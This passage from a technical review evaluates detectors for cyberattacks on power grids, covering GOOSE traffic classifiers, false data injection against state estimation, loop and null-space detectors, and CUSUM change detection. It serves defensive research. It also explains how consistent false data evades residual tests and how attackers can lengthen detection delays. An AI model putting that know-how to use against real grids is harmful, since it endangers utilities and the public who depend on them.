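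The model scored over 99% on accuracy, precision and recall, but the test was easy. The team had expanded a few hours of recordings into about a million messages and divided them at random between training and testing. Many test messages must have closely resembled training messages, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

Labelled training examples help when the attacks are familiar. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (Moore, 2026) compared a supervised random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with four anomaly detectors on simulated traffic. The forest found 96% of attacks, and 94% of its alarms were real. The best anomaly detector, a recurrent network that processes messages in order, found 85% of attacks, and 89% of its alarms were real. An autoencoder that examined one message at a time found almost as many attacks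 as the recurrent network, but only 45% of its alarms were real.

Moore nevertheless recommends the recurrent network because it took 1.1 milliseconds per prediction, while the forest took 21.8, and GOOSE messages have to arrive within four milliseconds. Moore says the software library probably inflated the forest's time. The four-millisecond limit matters only if a detector must approve each message before delivery. A detector that reads copies, like the one by Alberto and colleagues, does not delay the relay, and 20 milliseconds matter little compared with the minutes that staff need to respond. These figures are inference latencies and do not show how many malicious messages pass before the alarm.

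### How early is early detection?

Elbez, Nahrstedt and Hagenmeyer, in *Early Attack Detection for Securing GOOSE Network Traffic*, tried to raise the alarm before an attack had fully developed. Their model forecasts the volume of traffic several steps ahead and calculates a score from the forecast *x̂*:

*S* = *a*₁*x̂* + *a*₂*x̂*² − *a*₀

The three constants are chosen so that *S* is usually negative in normal traffic and positive when traffic rises. The detector adds each new *S* to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. It usually takes several high forecasts in a row to trigger an alarm.

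In simulations, the alarms came about 30 samples before the traffic changed, with false alarm rates between 0.4% and 1.1%. This lead is hard to interpret because a forecast from past traffic can extend a change that has already begun but cannot predict when an intruder will decide to attack. The method also gave alarms about 30 samples before attacks ended, which suggests that part of the lead comes from the simulation or from how the team counted it. The team reported the lead in samples, not seconds, and tested only attacks that disrupt communication.

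Looking for earlier steps of an attack is a more plausible way to gain time. *Advanced Persistent Threat Detection and Correlation for Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Presekal, 2025) includes a method that forecasts traffic among 27 simulated substations and compares the forecast with the actual traffic. One test attack was a stealthy network scan, which an attacker would normally run well before sending any command to a breaker.

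The inputs and tests of the four GOOSE detectors suggest what warning each could give.

| Detector | Possible warning before a physical effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lozano-Paredes and colleagues | Suppressed messages, if found before a fault makes them necessary; floods | Forgeries with correct counters and nearly normal timing |
| Presekal and colleagues | Scans and floods in unfamiliar protocols | Single forged messages |
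| Alberto and colleagues | Little, because the breaker receives a forged message at about the same time as the detector | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Elbez and colleagues | Disruption that builds up gradually | Attacks that leave the volume of traffic unchanged |

### Valid accounts and ordinary tools

The hardest intruder to detect is one who logs in with a valid account and works through the operators' own software, because the usual server then sends properly formed commands to the usual device. If the detector's features have the same distribution during the attack as during normal work, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so a detector set to flag 1% of ordinary sessions will flag 1% of the intruder's. Training on more data or waiting longer will not help, because the detector needs different features.

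Sen and colleagues warn that genuine devices may carry out permitted operations with damaging results, and propose putting alerts in context by linking those from different stages of an attack. For example, a scan, a first remote connection between two computers and a breaker command may each have an innocent explanation, but the three together are rarer. Linking alerts works only if the intruder leaves some unusual trace, and many of the traces at the large Polish plant looked like ordinary work.

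Counting commands can also help detect an attack. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, each breaker command on its own could have been genuine, but the number of commands would have stood out after the first few substations.

### When normal traffic changes

Maintenance causes the opposite problem by making legitimate traffic look unfamiliar. A replacement relay has a new hardware address, and a contractor's laptop may open connections that no other computer makes. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) lists new devices, manufacturers, locations and control processes among the causes of such shifts in traffic. Training data can also lack routine events. The Red Eléctrica recordings contained no switching operations, so a detector trained on them may raise a false alarm the first time a breaker opens normally.

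One remedy is to update the model continuously, as Elbez and colleagues' method does by adjusting its forecasts as traffic arrives. Their simulation included a lasting change such as new equipment might cause. But a model that adapts to slow changes may also adapt to an intruder who works slowly. Alberto and colleagues instead recommend recalibrating their detector at each new substation with clean local traffic. Staff must then be sure that the traffic is clean. At the large Polish plant, a recording made in the summer of 2025 could have included the intruder's traffic.

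A detector can perform much worse when it is moved to a new site without recalibration. Moore tested all five models on traffic from a second laboratory, and the forest's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.14. The second dataset lacked 8 of the forest's 21 features, which Moore replaced with zeros, so the change of site explains only part of the fall. The recurrent networks scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and Moore concludes that they transfer better.

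The scores may have a less favourable explanation, which is that a longer window raises the F1 score even of a detector that flags everything. Such a detector has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of windows that count as attacks. Moore counts a window of messages as an attack if any message in it is malicious, so *p* rises with the length of the window.

| Messages per case | Models | F1 at the second site | Share of attacks (*p*) that would give this score if the model flagged everything |
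|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random forest, simple autoencoder | 0.1414 for both | 7.6% |
| 5 | One recurrent network | 0.1978 | 11.0% |
| 10 | Two recurrent networks | 0.2568 for both | 14.7% |

Very different models got identical scores whenever their windows had the same length, and the implied share of attacks rose steadily with window length. Both patterns would be expected if all five models flagged nearly everything, so the recurrent networks' advantage may come only from how Moore counted attacks. Moore expects that resetting the thresholds with normal local traffic would recover much of the loss, but did not test this.

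Lozano-Paredes and colleagues' counter model did transfer from Spain to the laboratory, probably because GOOSE counters follow the same rules everywhere. These rules are simple enough to check without machine learning. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes a program that verifies the counters and uses the known repetition intervals to calculate how many messages should arrive. However, a careful intruder can obey the same rules. Timing is harder to imitate because forged messages arrive in addition to genuine ones, but normal timing differs from site to site, so a model that relies on it may transfer less easily.

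Wang tried to adapt a detector to a new site without labelled examples from that site. The method groups similar traffic at each site, matches the groups and finds a mathematical transformation that brings matched groups closer together. A classifier trained on the old site's labels can then classify the new site's traffic. Wang tested the method on a gas pipeline and a water tank, using each in turn as the old site, with a different kind of attack at each. Accuracy was 81% to 87%, compared with 29% to 55% for five ordinary classifiers without adaptation.

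This is a large improvement on a difficult task, but the adapted detector still got 13% to 19% of decisions wrong, and neither site was a power grid. The method also had access to the new site's unlabelled traffic, including attacks, during adaptation. Traffic from a newly opened substation would normally contain no attacks.

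## Classifiers that watch electrical measurements

False data injection can leave network traffic looking normal, because it changes only the values of the readings, which still arrive from the usual meters on the usual schedule. Control centres already test these values against the laws of physics when they run state estimation, and most detectors of false data start from that test.

### The check on the residual

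State estimation treats the grid as a set of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. In its simplest form, the model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid's state (mainly the voltage angles at the buses), and *e* is the meters' error. The matrix *H* converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would show. It depends on which buses the lines connect and on the lines' electrical properties. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) explains that this linear "DC" model ignores line resistance and assumes constant voltages. The more accurate "AC" model replaces *Hx* with a nonlinear function *h*(*x*).

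The estimator chooses the state that best fits the readings, and gives precise meters more weight:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/*σ*ᵢ², where *σ*ᵢ is the typical error of meter *i*. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the gap between the readings and the values that the estimate implies. The standard test combines the residuals into one number,

*J* = Σ (*r*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ)²

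and raises an alarm when *J* passes a threshold. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold for any false alarm rate they choose. With 68 readings and 27 unknowns, a threshold of 56.9 gives a false alarm in 5% of cases.

Suppose two meters measure the same power flow, each with a typical error of 0.2. The 5% threshold is then 3.84.

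| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 and 10.2 | 10.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker adds 5 to the first meter | 15 and 10.2 | 12.6 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 288 |
| Attacker adds 5 to both meters | 15 and 15.2 | 15.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 |

The test easily catches the change to one meter. It cannot catch the change to both, because the residuals are the same as before.

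### Why consistent false data pass

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the state. The new estimate is

*x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WHc* = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

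*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. In the example, *H* is a column of two ones and *c* is 5. Lowering the threshold does not help, since *J* has exactly the value it would have had without the attack.

The attacker needs to know *H* and to control enough meters. Liu and colleagues point out that both are difficult, because control centres guard the grid's configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and many meters are inside protected substations. However, in a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, shifting one chosen state variable by a chosen amount usually required controlling only 10 meters.

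The residual test also depends on having spare meters. With a single meter in the example, the estimate would equal the reading, the residual would be zero and any false value would pass. Sparse metering is common in the local distribution networks that serve customers. Sayghe and colleagues note that readings there may arrive every 15 minutes or less often, and that forecasts often replace missing readings.

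### Evidence outside the residual

A learned detector can use information that the residual leaves out, such as the grid's history. False readings may obey the laws of physics but describe a state that the grid rarely reaches. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three ordinary classifiers on normal readings and on simulated attacks of the 2011 kind, which shifted one or two state variables by 5%. The classifiers detected these attacks with F1 scores of at least 0.96. History is less useful against an attacker who replays old readings, because those readings are typical of the grid. Sayghe and colleagues list several statistical methods that fail in this case. To recognise a replay, a detector needs context such as today's weather or the readings from a few seconds earlier.

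A classifier can also compare each bus with its neighbours. A heatwave raises demand across a region, whereas false data may raise the reported demand at three buses and leave the surrounding ones unchanged. The wiring diagram shows how the flows on different lines must relate to each other. The meters' random errors are also informative, because synthetic readings can be too smooth.

### Training a graph neural network

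A graph neural network combines the readings at each bus with those of its neighbours on the wiring diagram. Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues built an early detector of this type and published datasets of simulated attacks (*Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks*, 2021).

Developers first simulate thousands of snapshots, each a set of readings taken at one moment. They alter some of them and label every bus "normal" or "attacked". The network starts with a list of numbers *h* for each bus, taken from its readings, and updates it in layers. Sadric and colleagues give a basic form of the update:

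new *h* = *σ*(*W* × average of the neighbours' *h* + *B* × the bus's own *h*)

In this formula, *W* and *B* are weights that the network learns, and *σ* is a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose *h* is a single number, the gap in megawatts between a bus's reading and its forecast, and training has produced *W* = −1 and *B* = 1. A bus with a gap of 5, whose neighbours have gaps of 0, 1 and 2, gets a new value of 4. If a heatwave gives all four buses a gap of 5, the new value is 0.

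One layer compares a bus only with its immediate neighbours. This may not be enough, because an attacker who falsifies the voltage angle at one bus must also alter the readings of flows to neighbouring buses to keep the data consistent, so the false readings form a small cluster. A second layer lets the detector compare the cluster with buses farther away. Adding many more layers can make the numbers the detector computes for all buses nearly identical, a problem known as oversmoothing.

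A final step turns each bus's numbers into a probability *q* that the bus is under attack. The training penalty is −log *q* for an attacked bus and −log(1 − *q*) for a normal one. For an attacked bus, the penalty is 0.11 if *q* is 0.9 and 2.3 if *q* is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

Developers then run the network on normal snapshots that were not in the training data. They can take the highest *q* in each snapshot as its score and set the threshold so that 99% of these scores fall below it. In use, a snapshot that scores above the threshold raises an alarm, and the buses with the highest *q* show where to look. Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks*, report that their graph network outperformed existing methods at both detecting and locating attacks in simulated grids. According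 to *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026), an alarm without a location leaves the grid's data too unreliable for corrective action.

The weak point of this approach is that it relies on simulated attacks. When Liu, Wu and Liu tested their near-perfect classifiers on three newer kinds of attack, the F1 scores fell to between 0 and 0.69. These classifiers were not graph networks, but any detector trained on labelled attacks can fail in the same way.

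### Attacks learned from past readings

The newer attacks work without knowing *H*. The attacker trains a neural network on past readings to learn which combinations of readings are physically possible. Xiao and Weng (2026) used such a network in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* to find out what residual tests can miss. They simulated six grids with 14 to 200 buses under the AC model, with 2% measurement noise.

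Xiao and Weng tried the standard test and a learned detector that scores readings by reconstruction error, as the autoencoders for GOOSE traffic do. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of normal readings, the standard test flagged 4.9% of attacked readings and the learned detector flagged 3.1%, so both were useless against this attack. When they tripled the size of the false change, the detectors still flagged only 7.6% and 5.4%.

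The residual test measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set of readings, so an attack that moves them from one possible set to another does not increase this distance. Xiao and Weng conclude that better design cannot overcome this problem in any detector based on residuals.

This conclusion applies to detectors that judge readings only by their physical consistency. The false readings in the experiment kept their normal pattern over time but shifted up or down by a roughly constant amount, so the attack might begin with a visible jump. The experiment does not show whether a detector that compares successive readings would catch the attack. The attack evaded detection less often when the attacker had fewer past readings, and much less often when the attacker controlled too few meters. Utilities can therefore make the attack harder by protecting their archives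 of past readings and some of their meters.

### Checking loops in the network

Loops in the wiring diagram give simple rules for checking readings. If three identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, the flows in the DC model obey

*P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ − *P*₁₃ = 0

Flows of 30, 20 and 50 megawatts satisfy this rule. If someone changes the first reading to 36, the mismatch is 6.

*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built from many such loops. The detector needs the wiring diagram but not the lines' electrical properties, because it estimates the coefficients in each rule from past readings. It combines the loops into one score by squaring the mismatches, adding them and taking the square root.

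Shorter loops have fewer coefficients to estimate and are therefore more reliable. For a loop of *k* lines and *T* past readings, the expected squared mismatch in normal operation is approximately

*σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)/(*T* − *k*))

With 20 past readings, estimation error adds 12% to the noise for a loop of three lines and 90% for a loop of ten. With 1,440 readings, it adds less than 1% for either, so the choice of loops hardly matters.

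The team compared the detector with others on four kinds of attack learned from data. The table gives the range of F1 scores for each grid.

| Grid | Loop detector | Similar rules learned without the wiring diagram | Standard residual test | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 44–50% | 30–32% | 28–38% | 34–56% |
| 30 buses | 92–96% | 57–60% | 20–50% | 58–60% |
| 57 buses | 98–99% | 72–76% | 16–19% | 44–56% |
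| 118 buses | 99–100% | 94–99% | 66–75% | 52–56% |

The wiring diagram helped most in the two middle-sized grids. In the smallest grid, the loop detector did badly, and the recurrent network beat it on two of the four attacks. If a third of the readings in that grid were under attack, a detector that flagged every reading would score 50%.

The loop detector cannot catch consistent false data, despite its high scores in larger grids. If an attacker raises the voltage angle at bus 1, *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃ rise by the same amount and the mismatch does not change. More generally, the coefficients *v* of every loop rule satisfy *v*ᵀ*H* = 0, so *v*ᵀ*Hc* is also zero. The detector catches attackers who have learned the grid's physics imperfectly. Li and colleagues argue that their test attack leaves the residual unchanged, but their algebra does not support this. The attack enlarges the part of the readings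 that does not fit the physics, which should make the residual larger.

### Small changes with large effects

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, studies smaller injections. Some combinations of changes in the grid's state hardly change the meter readings, so a small change in the readings can cause a large error in the estimated state. In a simulated example, the estimated state was wrong by more than 5% while the residual stayed at about 0.00005.

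The detector analyses a window of recent readings without a grid model. It divides each snapshot of readings by its overall size and subtracts the average, which preserves the physical relations between meters. It then applies singular value decomposition, which separates the strongest patterns in the data from directions that normally contain only noise. Each snapshot's score is its size in the noise directions.

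This method also depends on errors in the attacker's estimate of *H*, because an attacker who knew *H* exactly would leave no trace in the quiet directions. If the attacker estimates *H* from *T* past readings, the trace is roughly proportional to 1/√*T*, so four times as many readings halve it.

Measurement noise and missing meters also limit the detector. It worked with noise up to about 0.01 per unit (1% of the reference value), which is typical of PMUs. At about 0.08 per unit or more, an attacker could cause a 5% error in the estimated state without being detected. In the 14-bus grid, the F1 score fell by less than 0.2 when fewer than six meters were missing, but averaged just under 0.71 when ten were missing. The attack affected the estimate most when about half the meters were missing. A lack of alarms is therefore least reassuring when many readings are missing. In the 118-bus grid,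 which has more spare readings, the score fell by a similarly small amount with up to 134 meters missing.

Ordinary operations can also change the rules the detector has learned. Li and colleagues use the three-bus triangle to show that the loop rule disappears if the breaker on one line opens. If the reactance of one line (its opposition to alternating current) halves, so does that line's coefficient in the rule. The detector therefore has to relearn its rules after such changes.

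### Readings with too little noise

Some learned attacks can be detected because their readings are too consistent. Suppose a meter shows 9.8, 10.1, 10.3 and 9.8 under the same conditions. A neural network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 10.0, every time, because it cannot predict the random variation. If an attacker replaces real readings with such predictions, the false readings agree with one another better than real ones do, and *J* becomes unusually small.

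The standard test raises an alarm only when *J* is too large. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold, so their test flags any snapshot whose *J* is outside the central 95% of normal values. They simulated three kinds of learned attack under the AC model.

| Grid | Median *J*, normal | Median *J*, attacked | Standard test detects | Two-sided test detects | False alarm rate of two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
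| 14 buses | 40.2 | 1.9–10.0 | 1–5% | 89–93% | 4.0% |
| 118 buses | 354.7 | 8.0–16.0 | 2–5% | 99% | 4.1% |

This simple change produced a large gain, while more complicated anomaly detectors did worse on the full list of residuals. An isolation forest, which scores each data point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, flagged at most 0.5% of attacks. It flags residuals far from the usual ones, but the attacked residuals were bunched near the middle.

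The two-sided test's detection rate in the 14-bus grid fell to between 70% and 88% when the noise was correlated or did not follow a normal distribution. A classifier trained on 100 labelled attacked snapshots and 100 normal ones detected about 99% under the same conditions, with a false alarm rate of 6% to 10%. Even a 4% false alarm rate is troublesome, because it means about 12 false alarms a day when the grid's state is estimated every five minutes.

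The test works only if the attacker replaces the readings. If the attacker adds a consistent change to genuine readings, as in the two-meter example, the meters' own noise remains and *J* stays in its normal range. Xiao and Weng's attack also adds a change to genuine readings, so the two-sided test would probably miss it in most cases. The team did not consider attackers who know about the test and try to restore the missing noise. To detect these attacks, utilities may need evidence other than the readings, such as network traffic.

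### What attackers know and how long detection takes

The 2011 attack required detailed knowledge of the grid. The 2026 studies replace most of that knowledge with access to past readings.

| Study | What the attacker has | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Weng | Past readings and the general form of the power-flow equations, but not the lines' properties | A full grid model for the standard test; normal readings for the learned detector |
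| Li and colleagues, loop detector | Past readings | The wiring diagram and past readings |
| Li and colleagues, small injections | Plentiful past readings and, in most tests, control of every meter | A window of recent readings |
| Liu and colleagues, two-sided test | Past readings and control of the data on their way to the control centre | The existing state estimator and normal readings |

An intruder who spends months in a control network could plausibly copy an archive of readings. It is a stronger assumption that the intruder could change many readings at once without disturbing the rest. Li and colleagues describe their small-injection attack as a worst case for testing detectors, so its success in simulation is weak evidence of how likely it is on a real grid.

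All four studies measure how accurately a detector classifies readings, but none measures the time from the first false reading to the alarm. Liu, Wu and Liu report only computing time, which is 45.5 milliseconds for state estimation in the 118-bus grid and then less than a microsecond for their test. If misses were independent from one snapshot to the next, a detection rate of 89% would mean an alarm after 1.1 snapshots on average, but an attack that passes once may be more likely to pass again.

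The detector for small injections probably needs longer. Li and colleagues recommend a window of at least 240 readings, which takes eight seconds to fill with PMU data at 30 records a second, but 16 minutes with SCADA data at one reading every four seconds. The window can include readings from before the attack, so the detector does not have to wait for it to refill. However, the detector sets its threshold by dividing the scores in the window into a normal and an attacked group, which works only if the window contains enough attacked readings. When the team tested shorter windows, they kept the share of attacked readings constant, so the results do not show how many attacked readings must arrive before the first alarm.

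## How long to wait before raising an alarm

A detector with a fixed window uses as many readings for an obvious attack as for a faint one. Quickest change detection is the statistical theory of detecting a change in a data stream as soon as possible for a set false alarm rate. Its rules raise an alarm after a few readings if the readings are very unusual, and after many if each is only slightly unusual.

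### The CUSUM rule

Suppose that readings follow one probability distribution, *f*₀, in normal operation and another, *f*₁, once an attack begins. For each reading *x*, the detector calculates the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(*x*) = ln(*f*₁(*x*) ÷ *f*₀(*x*))

The ratio is positive if the reading is more likely during an attack and negative if it is more likely in normal operation. The standard rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total

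*W* = max(0, previous *W* + ℓ(*x*))

and raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. The reset at zero matters because normal readings push the total down. Without it, a quiet month would build up a large negative total, and an attack would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound.

If an attack raises a meter's readings by one standard deviation of the meter's noise, and the noise is normally distributed, then ℓ(*x*) = *x* − 0.5, where *x* is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the true value.

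| Reading *x* | ℓ(*x*) | Running total *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 2.0 |

The delay depends on two quantities. One is *γ*, the mean number of readings between false alarms. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*, which is the average of ℓ(*x*) over attacked readings. It is zero if attacked and normal data have the same distribution, and for a shift of *δ* standard deviations it equals *δ*²/2. If the threshold is ln *γ*, then, as Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the average delay in readings is roughly

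ln *γ* ÷ *D*

The total must reach ln *γ* to trigger an alarm, and during an attack it rises by *D* per reading on average. The threshold is a logarithm because normal noise rarely produces a high total, and each unit added to the threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer.

No rule can do much better. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) credits Lorden with showing in 1971 that this delay is the lower limit when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides with showing in 1986 that CUSUM attains the best possible delay. Both results measure the delay in the worst case, when the readings just before the attack have left the total at zero, and assume that the detector knows *f*₀ and *f*₁ and that readings are independent.

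### What a looser threshold saves

With a reading every four seconds, a 30-day month has 648,000 readings. If a utility accepts one false alarm a month, the threshold is ln 648,000 = 13.4. A shift of one standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5, so the delay is about 27 readings, or 107 seconds.

| Size of the shift | Divergence | Delay with one false alarm a month | Delay with one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
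| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 7.1 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 107 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 27 seconds | 20 seconds |

For a shift of one standard deviation, accepting 30 times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only 27 seconds. A shift half that size takes four times as long to detect. The formula is approximate, but a more precise version that allows for the total overshooting the threshold gives delays of 94 and 66 seconds, which differ by about the same amount.

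A utility that wants earlier alarms should therefore seek stronger evidence from its instruments before it loosens the threshold, since it cannot control the size of the attacker's shift. Meters with half the noise would double the shift as measured in standard deviations and cut the delay from 107 seconds to 27. Adding a second, independent meter that shows the same shift would instead double the divergence and cut the delay from 107 seconds to 54. A PMU with 30 readings a second would need 1.2 seconds if its readings were independent.

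CUSUM also needs fewer readings than a fixed window to detect the same shift. In the first example of waiting for evidence, the detector took the mean of 36 readings. Applied to consecutive blocks of 36, that method raises a false alarm about every 30 hours and takes about 36 readings on average to catch the shift. At the same false alarm rate, CUSUM catches it in about 20 readings on average.

All these delays are averages. In the example with one false alarm a month, the delay varies between attacks with a standard deviation of about 41 seconds. Xie and colleagues illustrate the role of chance by simulating a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation that begins at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the shift began, whereas the average delay for such a shift is roughly 250 readings. A threshold of 1 led to a false alarm at reading 112.

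Because Lorden's formula divides by *δ*²/2, an attacker who halves the shift has four times as long before the alarm. The product of size and duration therefore doubles, which favours patient attackers when a control program such as AGC adds up errors over time. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) starts from this formula to study an adversary who tries to stay unnoticed.

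### When nobody knows what the attack looks like

CUSUM requires *f*₁, but engineers do not know in advance how far an attacker will shift the readings, and a wrong guess can delay detection. Suppose they set the rule for a shift of one standard deviation, with a threshold of 13.4, and the attacker shifts the readings by half a standard deviation. The average of *x* − 0.5 is then zero, so the running total has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only by chance. This takes about 14 minutes, compared with 7 for a rule set to the right size. With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay is nearly 13 hours instead of 29 minutes.

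One remedy is to run several CUSUM rules at once, each tuned to a different attack size. With ten rules, the threshold has to rise by ln 10 = 2.3 to keep the overall false alarm rate the same, which adds about 18 seconds to the 107-second detection delay. This works for one meter, but a grid has hundreds, and an attacker can falsify any subset of them.

The usual alternative is the generalised likelihood ratio. For each possible starting time, the detector finds the false values that would best explain the readings, then calculates the evidence for an attack as if the attacker had used those values. Some imaginary attack always fits random noise a little better than no attack does, so even normal readings produce some evidence of an attack, and the threshold has to be higher. Designers limit this problem by excluding attacks below a minimum size from the fit.

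### Experiments on simulated grids in 2017 and 2018

In *Quickest Attack Detection in Smart Grid Based on Sequential Monte Carlo Filtering*, Chen and Wang (2017) tracked the voltage at one bus of a simulated grid with a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses about the state of the system (500 in this case). They fed the filter's estimation errors into a CUSUM rule with a threshold of about ln *γ*. The detector lengthened the interval between readings while they looked normal. As soon as they looked suspicious, it shortened the interval to gather evidence quickly.

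Chen and Wang report that polling the meter faster on suspicion saved over 92% of measurements and hardly lengthened the detection delay. However, they calculated the saving against the meter's maximum rate of a million readings a second, but compared the delay with that of a slower fixed rate. Their false alarm periods were also very short, at 100 to 1,000 readings. At the default interval in their illustration, eight microseconds, 1,000 readings would last eight milliseconds. Polling faster on suspicion is still attractive because CUSUM's delay in seconds shrinks almost in proportion to the interval between readings.

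In *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) simulated a 14-bus grid with 23 meters. Their detector ran two Kalman filters, which predict each set of readings from the previous state. One filter assumed no attack, and the other assumed the best-fitting attack. A CUSUM rule added up the difference between the two filters' results over time. At each step, the simulated attacker falsified each meter's reading with probability one half.

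CUSUM alone took an average of 48.0 steps to detect very small false values, with a false alarm about every 15,000 steps. Running two more tests alongside it cut the average delay to 39.5 steps. If a step lasted four seconds, these delays would be 192 and 158 seconds, with a false alarm about every 17 hours. The CUSUM rule was designed for attacks of at least 0.022, but the false values were no larger than 0.009, and this mismatch probably explains part of the delay.

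One of the two added tests uses the evidence from a single step, so it catches an attacker who injects false data in one step and then pauses for three to let the running total fall. The other compares the last 80 prediction errors with their distribution under normal operation and requires no assumptions about the attack. Kurt and colleagues found this second test the best of the three against very small persistent attacks, but they warn that such tests generally need more readings because they don't use what is known about attacks.

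*Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) presents a detector for false data that can change at every time step. The detector does not require a model of how the grid's state evolves. Zhang and Wang split the false data into a part that is consistent with the grid's physics and a part that is not. Their method can detect only the second part, so it would still miss the consistent attacks of 2011, however long it waited. Searching every possible set of attacked meters takes time that grows exponentially with the number of meters, so they developed a relaxed rule whose computing time grows only linearly.

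The relaxed rule adds up positive evidence and discards negative evidence, so its total never falls, even in normal operation. The threshold that guarantees a false alarm period of *γ* and the upper bound on the delay are both proportional to *γ* instead of ln *γ*. Going from one false alarm a day to one a month would multiply both by 30. With CUSUM and a known attack, the same change lengthens the delay by a third.

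### Their successors

*RoS-Guard* (Zhu, Huang and Yang, 2025), a direct successor, drops another unrealistic assumption, that the control centre knows the grid's electrical properties exactly. It allows the matrix *H* used in state estimation to lie anywhere within a specified range. In 500 simulated runs on the 14-bus grid, its detector had a shorter average delay than Zhang and Wang's at every false alarm period tested.

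Zhu and colleagues also consider computing time, since new readings keep arriving while a slow program is still processing the old ones. For a system with 256 measurements, a neural network on a graphics processor ran over 20 times faster than an exact method on an ordinary processor. The delays they measured were much shorter than the maximum they can guarantee. Combining the two formulas they prove gives a maximum of *αγ*/*ρ*², where *α* is the largest possible squared size of a set of readings, *γ* is the time between false alarms, and *ρ* is the smallest change the detector looks for. Since *α* is normally far larger than *ρ*², this maximum is longer than *γ*, so a utility would have to set the threshold by experiment.

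*Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (Du, Wang and Guo, 2026) compared delay with physical damage. Its detector watches the frequency, the power exchanges and the AGC commands in a simulated grid with two areas. It repeatedly uses the last 300 readings to estimate the parameters that link these quantities, and it raises an alarm when a parameter moves more than four standard deviations from its recent average. The paper compared this detector with an observer, which checks readings against a physical model, and an LSTM autoencoder, a recurrent network, with all three set to a false alarm rate of about 1% per decision.

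| Test | Parameter estimates | Observer | LSTM autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False frequency in one area, rising slowly | 2.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| False frequency in both areas, rising together | 25.8 seconds | Not detected | 45 seconds |
| False alarm rate, usual load | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate, load fluctuating twice as strongly | 1.2% | 3.7% | 59.4% |

Without a response, the true frequency fell to 59.5 hertz after 61 seconds in the one-area attack and after 72 seconds in the two-area attack. In the two-area attack, detection from the parameter estimates left 46 seconds to respond, and detection by the autoencoder left 27 seconds. Few control rooms could diagnose an alert that quickly. Du and colleagues intend the alarm to switch generators to local control automatically, which makes false alarms more serious. At one decision a second, even a 1% false-alarm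 rate would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

In a three-area grid, the detector caught the attack within 2.4 seconds under all 125 combinations of sudden load changes. Without an attack, three of the same combinations caused false alarms, each after 31.4 seconds. Du and colleagues suggest that operators could use this difference in timing to tell load changes from attacks. That would work only if operators knew when the disturbance began, but they cannot see when an attack starts.

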